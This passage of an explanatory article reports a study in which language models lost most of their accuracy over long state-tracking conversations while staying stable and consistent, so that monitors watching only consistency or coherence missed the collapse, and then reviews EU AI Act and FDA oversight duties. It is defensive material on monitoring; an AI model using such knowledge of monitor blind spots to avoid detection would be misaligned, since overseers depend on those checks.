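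Şenol tested three language models on keeping track of changing information, such as the stock in several warehouses, over conversations of 100 turns. A program calculated the correct answer at each turn. The models were right about 60% of the time in the first five turns and about 10% of the time after turn 20. Their accuracy fell even in conversations where the questions did not get harder.

For one of them, GPT-4o-mini, Şenol also measured several signs of quality that don't require the correct answer:

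| Measure | Turns 1–5 | Turns 81–100 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 0.61 | 0.08 |
| Stability: similarity of the reasoning when the model answers the same question several times | 0.94 | 0.98 |
| Consistency: how often those repeated answers agree | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| Coherence: absence of contradictions between steps | 0.54 | 0.47 |

Şenol's explanation is that a model can settle on a wrong stock count and then reason from it in the same way every time. A monitor that watched for falling consistency would have detected nothing while the model lost most of its accuracy. Consistency fell only after that, and slowly.

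A detector can catch many more changes when it has data on which answers are right. In a separate test, Şenol gave the models a correct summary at each turn, which prevented the collapse, and then made the questions harder partway through. A cumulative-sum test on accuracy detected 13 to 15 of 18 such changes, depending on the model, while the same kind of test on coherence detected 5 to 8. However, with thresholds set on GPT-4o-mini, the accuracy test gave false alarms in 3 of 12 unchanged conversations with another model, Llama-3 70B.

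These were small or older language models, nobody was watching them, and the collapse happened within one conversation instead of over months. But such detectors could miss a drift at the reactor in the same way. A prediction that rises by 0.1 °C a day remains smooth, plausible and repeatable, so a monitor that checks only the prediction would not flag it.

### Who has to watch

The EU's AI Act divides responsibility between the companies that provide high-risk AI systems and the organisations that use them. High-risk systems include many AI medical devices and safety components in the supply of electricity, gas and water. Under Article 14, providers must design these systems so that the people overseeing them can understand their limits, notice anomalies and unexpected performance, and override or stop them. Overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, though the prescribing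 experiment suggests that awareness alone gives weak protection.

Article 26 requires users such as hospitals and utilities to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to monitor the system according to the provider's instructions. Users who find that the system may pose a risk must tell the provider and suspend its use.

These duties do not apply yet. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk uses and in August 2027 for AI in products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. The 2026 Omnibus, which amends the Act, moved those dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026).

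The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had listed 1,016 AI-enabled medical devices by March 2025, according to Guan and colleagues. The FDA warned in its January 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, that the performance of such devices can change after they enter use. If manufacturers rely on monitoring to control this risk, the FDA asked them to explain how they will collect data, detect changes in performance, correct problems and inform users. FDA guidance is not legally binding, and this draft is written for manufacturers, so a hospital still has to decide who on its staff will compare the predictions with what happened to the patients.
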